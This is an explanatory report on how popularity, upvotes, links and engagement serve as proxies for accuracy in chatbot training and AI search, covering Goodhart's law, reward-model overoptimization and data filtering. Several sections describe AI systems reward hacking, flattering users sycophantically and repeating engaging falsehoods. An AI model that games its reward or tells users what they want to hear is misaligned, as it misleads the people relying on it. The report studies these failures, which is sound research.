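# Popularity as a proxy for truth in chatbots and AI search

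## What proxies, popularity and engagement mean for a chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot a question want an accurate answer. Its developers want that too, among other things. But nobody can check every sentence in a collection of trillions of words, or every reply to every user. Developers and search companies therefore use things a computer can count, such as links to a page, upvotes on a post, ratings of a reply and minutes spent in a conversation. What developers want, here accurate answers, is the *target*, and a measurable quantity they use in its place is a *proxy*. *Popularity* means how often people repeat a claim, or how much they link to, upvote or search for a page, a site or a name. *Engagement* means what users do, such as replying, returning or staying longer. A system built to score well on these proxies may give answers that are widespread or well liked but false.

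### One question on its way through a chatbot

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) looked for twelve disputed medical claims in the text used to train language models (the parts of chatbots that produce the words). One was the claim that magnet therapy helps arthritis, which they class as debunked. They estimated that about 330 documents support this claim in Dolma, an open collection of 2.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Of the sampled documents that took a side, 66% supported it. In C4, an older and smaller collection, the share was 95%.

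The documents supporting the twelve claims came mostly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from peer-reviewed research. This is probably to be expected, since people who sell magnetic bracelets have a reason to write about them and few rheumatologists write about why they don't prescribe them.

Popularity can enter before any training, when the text is collected. Some builders of text collections keep only the pages that readers linked to or upvoted. Even without such a filter, repetition works a little like voting, since a claim that appears on a hundred pages comes up a hundred times in training.

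In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that might come next (Lin 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, to make that token more probable. After the words "magnets can relieve", a model trained on many shop pages will put a high probability on "pain". The procedure never checks whether magnets relieve pain. When pretraining ends, the weights stop changing and hold a compressed, lossy record of which text tends to follow which. Lin objects to calling this an average of the internet. The wording of a question and the settings for choosing words both affect which part of the record comes out, so a claim made in most of the text may not appear in most of the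 answers.

A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions, so developers train it further. They first train it on examples of instructions with good responses. Then they usually train it on human preferences, using a *reward model*. People compare replies to the same question and mark the ones they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict those preferences as a score. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot's weights toward replies that score well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the model it started as.

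A reward model's score is a guess at what people would prefer, and their preference is only a guide to what is true. Someone with sore knees may well prefer a hopeful reply with five tips for choosing a bracelet to being told there is no good evidence that bracelets help. If a company trains its reward model on whether users write back or return the next day, it is partly training the chatbot to keep users engaged.

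Jia and colleagues tested the twelve claims on four general-purpose models, which had already had some tuning, and on several models adapted for medicine. Three of the general-purpose models came from collections open to inspection and were small by current standards. None of the three denied that magnets help arthritis, but they did much better on most of the other claims. The four general-purpose models together refuted the false claim in 85% of replies to direct questions.

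The claim about magnets stood out because few documents opposed it. Dolma holds an estimated 46,000 documents that support a link between vaccines and autism, well over a hundred times as many as support the magnet claim, but they make up only 31% of the documents that either support or oppose the link. Jia and colleagues found that the share of supporting documents tracked the models' errors better than the number did, but the result is only suggestive because it rests on twelve claims.

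Many chatbots now add a web search. A *search-grounded model* retrieves web pages and writes its answer from them. The surrounding software sends a query to a search engine and places text from some of the results in the model's input, next to the user's question. The model's weights don't change. Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its ordinary search results, is one example. Popularity can also influence which pages the model receives, because links from other sites have long helped a page rank well in search.

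Retrieved text affects some models more than others. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) tested four models on fifty myths, such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 8% of the myths as true when given no passage, and 51% when the input included a passage arguing for the myth. Llama 4's rate fell from 8% to 4%. The researchers had models write those passages, so this was a stress test. With an ordinary passage from a web collection, Llama 4 marked none of the myths as true and Gemini marked 10%.

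The person who asked about magnets sees only one fluent paragraph and cannot tell which parts come from pretraining, which from raters' preferences and which from the search engine's top results. If they press the thumbs-up button, that reaction may be used in the next round of tuning.

### Goodhart's law

The standard name for what can go wrong with a proxy, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks could not control inflation directly, so many set targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had picked.

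At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a banking blog, describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). "Target" here means the measure people chase, which this report calls the proxy. Strathern's wording is more absolute than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more useful definition for work on AI: a Goodhart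 effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Quality may then fall, or just stop rising, while the score continues to rise.

The usual explanation in economics is that people respond to incentives. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated data and then publishes it. People whose outcomes will be predicted with the formula then alter their own data, at some cost, to get a better prediction, and they have most reason to alter whatever the formula weights most heavily. Website owners who collect links to rank higher are in much the same position.

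The law can hold for a training process even though the process has no incentives in that sense. To *optimise* is to keep changing something in whichever direction raises a score. The simplest way is a cut-off, as when the builder of a text collection keeps every page above a certain number of upvotes. Tuning is more gradual. If replies with citations score slightly higher than replies without, each round of training makes citations slightly more likely, whether or not the cited works support the point. After thousands of rounds the model cites constantly, although nobody has cheated and nobody at the company necessarily wanted this.

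*Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a very similar case. The experiment trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward for surface features that included citations and legalese. Over roughly 15,000 scorings, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward it stood in for stayed near zero. The proxy was crude, so the result clearly demonstrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often commercial chatbots have this problem.

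A better proxy withstands more optimisation before it fails. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model toward kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score starts to follow superficial signs of quality. Pretraining also relies on a proxy, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes its objective as at best a proxy for the true goal. How fast a proxy fails, and whether more optimisation then does active harm, are mathematical questions.

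### Four meanings of "popular"

Arguments about chatbots and popularity often slide between four different things.

One proxy for truth is how many pages repeat a claim. This is quite a good first guess, because independent writers all put Paris in France, while their mistakes tend to differ. Repetition also helps a model learn. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the more often a fact occurs in the training text, the more likely the model is to recall it correctly. The guess fails when the repetitions are copies. If fifty shops paste in the same manufacturer's blurb, their fifty pages are still only one source.

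A model may also be less likely to reject a falsehood that is common. In an exploratory analysis, *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that a statement's estimated frequency correlated with the odds that a model would decline to call it false. This resembles the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems truer to people who have encountered it before.

Heavy traffic can be some evidence that a site is reliable, because visitors tend to return to sites that served them well and a large readership gives errors more chances to be noticed. But traffic reflects the site as a whole. A newspaper with ten million readers can run a credulous article about magnets, and a ranking by site traffic would favor that article partly because of people who came for the sports pages.

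Another proxy is how often people search for a name. Search volume has some use as a filter against junk, because a clinic or brand that nobody looks up may be obscure for a good reason or may not exist. But it measures attention, which has many causes. A product recall will raise it, and so will an advertising campaign that doesn't change the product.

The last proxy is whether users like an answer, and its value depends on what they can check. Users can run code or follow directions to the station, so their approval of such answers is good evidence that the answers are right. A person who asks about arthritis mostly cannot check the reply and has to judge it by its clarity, its tone and whether it fits what they already thought. Engagement is an even weaker proxy, because a muddled answer may keep someone there for another five questions when the right one would have let them leave after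 ten seconds.

Favouring popular sites, repeating majority opinions and flattering users are different behaviours, so evidence of one does not establish the others. An audit showing that AI search favours heavily visited sites does not show that models repeat majority opinions, and a model may flatter its users with claims that hardly anyone else makes.

### Repeating, inventing and flattering

False answers differ in a similar way. If a chatbot tells a user that magnets ease arthritis because most of its training text says so, it has repeated a common error. This is an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that a model gives because it is likely under the text it learned from, and TruthfulQA is the best-known test for it. If the chatbot backs the claim with a clinical trial that never took place, it has invented a fact. If it agrees about magnets only because the user has just praised their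 own magnetic bracelet, that is *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same distinctions. It treats imitation and sycophancy as systematic results of what a system optimises for, unlike accidental confabulation.

Language models imitate errors that are common in their training text, but they invent facts where the text is scarce. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. These errors involve facts that the text rarely mentions and that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Repeating the facts more often would help with such errors, but whether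 repetition reduces imitated errors depends on what is repeated.

Flattery can occur even when the model gives the right answer to a neutral question. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested three chatbots on false beliefs about the brain, such as the idea that we use only 10% of it. The chatbots erred 26–27% of the time when asked directly whether such statements were correct. When the researchers put the same myths into requests a teacher might make, such as one for exercises to unlock the other 90%, the chatbots let the myth pass in 51–66% of cases. Errors fell to 14–24% when the request also told them to correct unsupported assumptions, so the chatbots were able to correct many of the myths they had let pass.

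How bad a chatbot's false answers might get also depends on their cause. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) contrasts falsehoods that a model copies from human text, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years' bad luck, with falsehoods that training selects because they earn clicks. Copying limits a model to mistakes that people already make, whereas selection for clicks could favour falsehoods that attract more clicks than any now in circulation, perhaps without the developers' knowledge.

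Models copy popular myths less than the contents of the web might suggest. The four models that Koopman and Zuccon tested accepted between 8% and 24% of the psychology myths when asked neutrally, compared with 51% and 63% in the human results they used for comparison. Models also made fewer errors than teachers on the direct questions about the brain, where teachers typically get 40–60% wrong.

At least one result goes in the other direction. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people and models on 28 statements about autism, and the people endorsed significantly fewer of the myths. The models did better than people on myths widely debunked in the scientific literature, such as the idea that screen use causes autism. They did worst relative to people on claims about autistic people's social and emotional lives, for example that they have no empathy. This fits the pattern Jia and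 colleagues found with magnets and vaccines. A popular myth seems to mislead models less when its rebuttal is popular too, and magnet therapy has had too few critics for that.

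## Why selecting for popularity can select against accuracy

People may link to a page about arthritis because it is right, or because it is short, hopeful or funny. A small model can separate these reasons. It treats a page's popularity P, here the links it attracts measured on some suitable scale, as a sum:

P = A + B

A is the part of a page's popularity that it earns by being accurate. B is its *appeal*, the part that comes from everything else that attracts links. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero, so a page with A = 1 is more accurate than average and a page with A = −1 is less accurate. The standard deviations σA and σB measure how much pages differ in accuracy and in appeal. The numbers below are invented to show the mechanism.

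If accuracy and appeal are independent, the average accuracy of pages with popularity p is

E[A | P = p] = p × σA² / (σA² + σB²)

The fraction is accuracy's share of the variation in popularity. When σA and σB are both 1, the fraction is 1/2, so pages with a popularity of 4 have an average accuracy of 2, and the other 2 points come from appeal. When σB is 3 and σA is still 1, the fraction is 1/(1 + 9), so pages with the same popularity have an average accuracy of 0.4. Popularity is then a much weaker guide to accuracy, but more popular pages are still more accurate on average.

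It can point the wrong way only if accurate pages tend to be less appealing. This is plausible for magnets, where the honest answer is the disappointing one. If ρ is the correlation between accuracy and appeal, each extra point of popularity changes average accuracy by

slope = (σA² + ρσAσB) / (σA² + σB² + 2ρσAσB)

The slope's numerator is the covariance of accuracy with popularity, and its denominator is the variance of popularity. With σA = 1, σB = 3 and ρ = −0.5, the slope is (1 − 1.5)/(1 + 9 − 3), or about −0.07, so the most popular pages are less accurate than average.

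| σA | σB | ρ | Slope | Average accuracy of the most popular 1% | Chance that the more popular of two pages is the more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.88 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.07 | −0.50 | 44% |

Even with a slope as small as −0.07, a filter that kept only the most popular 1% of these pages would leave a collection half a standard deviation less accurate than the web it started from. Choosing between two pages at random would find the more accurate one more often than choosing the page with more links.

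The slope is negative only when ρ is below −σA/σB, which is −1/3 here. Since no correlation can be below −1, this can happen only if appeal varies more than accuracy. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derived the same slope for everything above a high cut-off and concluded that a negative correlation helps. This is correct under their assumption that the goal varies more than the error. With σA = 3 and σB = 1, for example, the slope rises from 0.9 at zero correlation to about 1.07 at ρ = −0.5. A trade-off between accuracy and appeal is therefore harmful on subjects where accuracy earns few links anyway, probably because readers cannot recognise it.

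### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, and the example can show all of them.

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a proxy also selects for whatever else affects it. A very popular page is probably accurate, but it probably also happens to appeal to people for other reasons, so it tends to be less accurate than its popularity suggests. In the first row of the table, the most popular 1% of pages have an average accuracy of 1.88, while the most accurate 1% average 2.67. The correlation between popularity and accuracy is 0.71 over all the pages but only about 0.30 within the most popular 1%, so popularity is much more useful for finding accurate pages than for ranking them against one another. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

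*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional Goodhart, the error that comes from selecting on an imperfectly correlated proxy, with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since you can "just use Bayes". For web pages, that means multiplying each page's popularity by the slope of accuracy on popularity to get an unbiased forecast of its accuracy. This improves the forecast but may not improve the choice of page, because halving every page's score leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking changes only if the slope differs between kinds of page and the ranker knows how, for instance if links to a shop should be discounted more than links to a hospital.

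*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Sometimes designers fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases. Sometimes a different process takes over, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Suppose popularity is the sum of accuracy and appeal, and one page in a hundred is the kind that can go viral. Appeal has a standard deviation of 10 among these pages and 1 among all the others. Accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 throughout and is independent of appeal. Average accuracy is then about 1.5 at a popularity of 3 and about 1.9 at 4, but it falls to about 0.3 at 6 and 0.1 at 10. Someone who had studied only pages with a popularity up to 3 would expect an average accuracy of about 5 at a popularity of 10.

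Both of those effects come from choosing among existing pages, whereas *causal* Goodhart comes from changing them. If a company buys advertising that adds 4 points to a page's popularity, the first formula (with equal spreads) would predict 2 more points of accuracy, but the text would be no more accurate than before. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises students' grades, which doesn't increase what they know. A planner can also do this by accident. Building many windmills in a windy place can slow the wind, making the wind-speed model used to choose the site inaccurate.

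In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. A bracelet seller who learns that links determine which pages a chatbot receives has a reason to make her page more appealing but not to make it more accurate. The traditional illustration is a story, possibly untrue, in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras for the reward.

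A simulation by Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, showed a milder effect. Over 20 rounds, one language model rewrote documents to resemble those that a second model had ranked highest, and a third judged their quality. Resemblance to the top-ranked documents became a weaker sign of quality in all six subject areas, but average quality hardly changed in several of them.

### How much optimisation a reward model can take

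Tuning a chatbot also selects among the replies it might give. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes the ideal result of tuning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Each reply's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. Replies with high rewards become more common, and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

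If the reward is accuracy plus appeal, this reweighting changes average accuracy by (σA² + ρσAσB)/λ, which has the same sign as the slope for web pages. With σA = 1, σB = 3 and no correlation, the replies gain nine points of appeal for every point of accuracy. If ρ is −0.5 instead, accuracy falls from the first step of tuning, and a stronger penalty reduces the drop but doesn't prevent it.

Real reward models tend to help at first and do harm later. The standard measurement is from 2022. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller proxy models learned to predict its choices. The researchers then optimised a chatbot's replies against a proxy and recorded the gold score. One method, *best-of-n*, generates n replies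 and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning, which shifts the chatbot's weights gradually. The gold scores followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, with the original chatbot's score set to zero, and log is the natural logarithm. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the chatbot from the original, and is the square root of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This divergence is the logarithm of how many times more probable each reply has become, averaged over the optimised chatbot's replies. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 replies gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a distance of about 2.4. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the gain shrinks. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

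The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and his co-authors fitted the best-of-n formula to experiments with up to 1,000 replies, then found that it held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the original chatbot worked much like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score available at a given distance from that chatbot.

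The accuracy-plus-appeal example cannot produce such a peak if both parts are normally distributed, because average accuracy then changes by the same amount for every unit of d. A proxy that helps at first therefore keeps helping. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their own version of the formula, and they attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer replies were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will reward length without limit, even past the point where people would stop reading.

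The gold model stands in for people's preferences, so its score can rise while accuracy falls, and the curves wouldn't show the drop. The experiment therefore probably understates the problem for anyone whose goal is accuracy.

Later work mostly supports the pattern of quality rising and then falling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that tune a chatbot on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well when GPT-4 judged quality. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

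How many ratings a company needs before it can optimise harder is a newer question. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a model with normally distributed rewards, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed. The smaller of the two sets the ceiling. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gold score followed √log M closely. That is very slow growth: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. To put it another way, doubling K usefully means squaring the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million. A chatbot with a billion users can collect ratings on that scale.

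### Rare, very large errors

Under a normal distribution, values far above the average almost never occur. Links and fame are distributed differently, since a few pages attract thousands of times as many links as a typical page. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether optimising a proxy works can depend on the tail of the proxy's error. When popularity is the proxy for accuracy, the error is appeal. Suppose that appeal is independent of accuracy and heavy-tailed, and that accuracy has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the cut-off for popularity rises, the average accuracy of the pages above it falls back to the average for all pages, which is no better than picking pages at random. An extremely popular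 page almost certainly owes its popularity to extreme appeal. If appeal has light tails instead, and accuracy has no upper limit, the average accuracy of the selected pages rises without limit.

A penalty on drift does not prevent this. Suppose a reward model gives some absurd reply a score of one million. If the chatbot gives that reply once in 100,000 conversations, its average reward rises by 10, although almost all users see the same replies as before. The KL divergence, which measures the drift, barely changes as long as such replies were not too rare in the original model, and a heavy tail guarantees that they were not. The theorem shows that the penalty allows such a chatbot, but not that training would produce one.

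The available measurements are fairly reassuring. Kwa and his co-authors examined two open reward models. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, and the one ambiguous case involved strings of random text that a working chatbot would not write. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require more than twice the KL divergence of best-of-1,000, for almost no gain in reward. However, both models are small by today's standards, and a search like this can miss high-scoring inputs.

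If reward models have light tails, something else must cause gold scores to fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, and they show that a small dependence is enough. Suppose that appeal averages zero at every level of accuracy but varies only among pages of middling accuracy. The proxy is then unbiased at every level and has no heavy tail. But only middling pages can get a large boost from appeal, so they fill the top of the ranking, and stricter selection will never raise the accuracy of the top pages above the middling range.

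*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If c is the correlation between proxy and goal over all candidates, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/c² − 1) may do harm. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 requires keeping at least about half of the candidates. At 0.99, one can keep as few as the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A much lower correlation can be enough when errors are normal. In the first row of the table, the top 1% of pages were much more accurate than average with a correlation of just 0.71.

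Heavier tails are not always worse, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal's value is low. Optimising the proxy drove the goal to its minimum, and did so faster when the error had a lighter tail. Judging whether a popularity measure is safe to optimise therefore requires knowing both how large its errors can get and how they relate to accuracy.

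*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents the most pessimistic recent theory. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that pursues almost any fixed proxy for good outcomes will cause a catastrophe, but limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount makes the same proxy useful. The agents in this theory choose among a vast number of possible futures, nearly all worthless. A search engine choosing among existing pages about arthritis faces a much less extreme choice, so the catastrophe result doesn't apply, but moderate optimisation may still work better than extreme optimisation.

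### When the crowd is right

The case for popularity rests on an old theorem about juries, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that n voters answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability q, and that their errors are independent. With an odd number of voters, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

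where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. On average, about 61 of the 101 voters are right, give or take 5, and the majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer are right.

If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives the majority a 25% chance of being right with 11 voters and a 2% chance with 101. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right on questions where the typical voter does better than chance, but more likely to be wrong where the typical voter does worse.

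Both kinds of question turned up among the medical claims that Jia and colleagues traced. Of the Dolma documents that took a side, 69% were right about vaccines and autism, but only 34% were right about magnets and arthritis. A vote among these documents would settle the vaccine question correctly and the magnet question wrongly, and more documents of the same kind would only make both verdicts firmer. (The "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that more people give than respondents predict, is an attempt to rescue questions of the second kind.)

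Web pages also break the theorem's other assumption, independence, because people copy them. Suppose 101 pages are each right 60% of the time, but 21 of them, about a fifth, repeat the same manufacturer's blurb, so they are all right or all wrong. When the blurb is right, the majority is almost certain to be right. When it is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 80 pages are, which happens about 28% of the time. Overall, the majority is right about 71% of the time, compared with 98% if all 101 pages were independent, and does worse than a majority of just 11 independent pages.

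If 41 of the 101 pages are copies of the blurb, the majority is right 60% of the time, which is no better than relying on the blurb alone.

Looser kinds of dependence, as when writers rely on the same textbook or press release, also reduce the effective number of independent pages. If the correlation between any two pages' verdicts is r, the share of correct pages among n varies as much as it would among n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.1, 101 pages are equivalent to about 9 independent pages, and a million are equivalent to about 10.

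If newspapers check claims before repeating them and drop those that fail, each copy is still partly independent evidence. A shop that pastes in a supplier's text has checked nothing, so its copy adds no such evidence. Links may not be independent either, because people can link only to pages they have found, and they mostly find pages that already have many links. A page that gained links early by luck may keep gaining them from people who never compared it with anything else.

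## Choosing training text by how popular it is

A developer training a model on a few trillion tokens has to choose them from a much larger web. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation's public archive of web pages, much of which is spam, menus, privacy notices and copies. *CuraWeb* (2026) deleted exact copies from twelve years of the archive, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Many of the copies were probably the same page, collected again in a later year. This method would still keep near-copies, such as shop pages that print the same blurb above different addresses.

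Simple rules then remove adult sites, garbled text and pages in the wrong language. Billions of documents remain, far more than anyone could read, and every dull or broken page in the training text takes the place of a useful one. Developers therefore use a small model to choose which pages to keep.

### How a quality classifier works

A *quality classifier* scores each page by how much it resembles text that the developers consider good. To build one, they collect positive examples, such as Wikipedia articles, and negative examples, which are usually random web pages that they haven't checked for quality. They train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. It then gives every page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the page came from the positive set. The developers discard pages that score below a chosen cut-off.

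Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score of an ideal classifier that has seen equal numbers of both kinds of example:

s(x) = p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + p₋(x))

Here p₊(x) is how common a page like x is among the positive examples, and p₋(x) is how common it is on the ordinary web. If one kind of page makes up 4% of the positives and 1% of the web, it scores 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A kind that makes up 10% of both scores only 0.5, even though it is more common among the positives than the first kind. The classifier therefore favours pages that are rare on the ordinary web as well as common among the positives.

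When Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on text filtered this way, stricter filters generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But the strictest filters often made the models worse at predicting the positive examples themselves. The filters seem to help mainly by removing noise, and the researchers conclude that the "quality" the filters measure is closer to style or subject matter.

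The procedure doesn't check whether a page is accurate. The most common type of classifier scores a page only by the words and short runs of words it contains. Adding "do not" to the key sentence of a long article about magnets would reverse the sentence's meaning but barely change the article's score.

### From upvoted links to upvoted answers

The best-known collection filtered by popularity is WebText, which Radford, Wu and colleagues built to train OpenAI's GPT-2 and described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). Checking pages by hand would have been too expensive, so they relied on Reddit, where users post links and vote on them. They collected the pages linked from posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes), about 8 million documents in all. They took karma as a sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just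 funny". At least two of those three reasons count as appeal in the previous section's model.

To enter WebText, a page needed only three karma, but somebody also had to post it on Reddit. OpenAI did not release WebText, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined OpenWebText, an open replica. They found that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, and the *Daily Mail* was also in the top ten. A filter like this is probably good at excluding bracelet shops, whose pages few Reddit users post, but worse at excluding credulous newspaper articles.

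GPT-3, released in 2020, needed far more text than Reddit users had voted on. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier to pick out the pages in Common Crawl that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books. Votes on a few million pages thus helped decide which pages to include from billions that nobody had voted on.

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared many such filters by training a new model on the output of each. The best classifier learned from 200,000 positive examples and 200,000 random web pages. Half the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with responses, and half from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues paired each ELI5 question with its highest-scoring answer, and kept the pair only if the answer had at least 5 karma, the question had at least 0, and the thread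 had at least three comments. They then kept the 10% of web pages that the classifier scored highest.

The table gives results for models with about 7 billion weights, all trained with the same settings. CORE is the average score on 22 tests, where guessing would score 0 and perfect answers 100. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions, so guessing scores 25%.

| Positive examples for the classifier | CORE | MMLU |
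|---|---|---|
| Instructions and upvoted ELI5 answers | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4% |
| Wikipedia, upvoted links and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Upvoted links (OpenWebText2) | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The classifier based on ELI5 raised the MMLU score from 25.5% to 38.3% when Li and colleagues also used a higher learning rate, which means larger changes to the weights at each step. Stricter selection also helped over the range they tried. The CORE score was 38.7 when they kept the top 20% of pages, 39.8 at 15% and 41.0 at 10%.

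But the classifier based on upvoted links, the closest in the table to WebText, did worse than no classifier. Gururangan and colleagues mention a similar result from 2021, in which aggressive filtering with GPT-3's classifier lowered a model's performance.

Reddit users voted on both the ELI5 answers and the links, so votes alone cannot explain why one helped and the other did not. An upvoted ELI5 answer is an explanation, which is close to what the tests require, while an upvoted link often leads to a news story. Every ELI5 example had high karma, so the comparison cannot show whether upvoted answers make better examples than ignored ones. Li and colleagues also found that asking people to judge quality directly had only limited value for picking training text.

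### Links as a filter

Choosing training text by links has worked less well than choosing it by votes on answers. Li and colleagues tried PageRank, the measure behind the early Google search engine, which rates a site by how many other sites link to it and how highly those sites are rated themselves. They split their web text into fifths by PageRank and trained a model on each. All five models scored between 26.1 and 27.3 on CORE, below the 27.8 scored by a model trained on a random sample of all the text.

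*Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) also found no improvement from choosing text by a PageRank-like score. It reports more success with *betweenness*, which measures how often a site lies on the shortest path of links between two others. Facebook and YouTube rank near the top on this measure, and personal blogs and small company sites near the bottom. Text from the top sites helped with symbolic reasoning, while text from the bottom sites helped with science, factual knowledge and common sense. Models trained on an even mixture of the two scored 41.4% on average, against 39.8% for models trained on text chosen at random. The gains are small and the models had only 1.4 billion weights, but one would expect text from the top sites to help more with factual knowledge if well-connected sites were a better source of it.

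Links also influence which pages reach the archive. Common Crawl cannot visit every page, so it favours sites only a few links away from many others. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, scored three million pages with ten classifiers to see how well this works. In a simulation with room for 10% of the pages, visiting the best-connected sites first found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting sites in random order. A crawler given the locations of the high-scoring pages in advance would have found 4 to 8 times as many. Language is part of the problem, because classifiers trained on English score pages in other languages erratically. In this study, too, quality means a classifier's score, so the result is not direct evidence about accuracy.

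### What the open datasets of 2025 and 2026 use

Few open datasets still filter text directly by popularity. The classifiers that Ostendorff surveyed use only a page's text, and popularity affects them mostly through their training examples.

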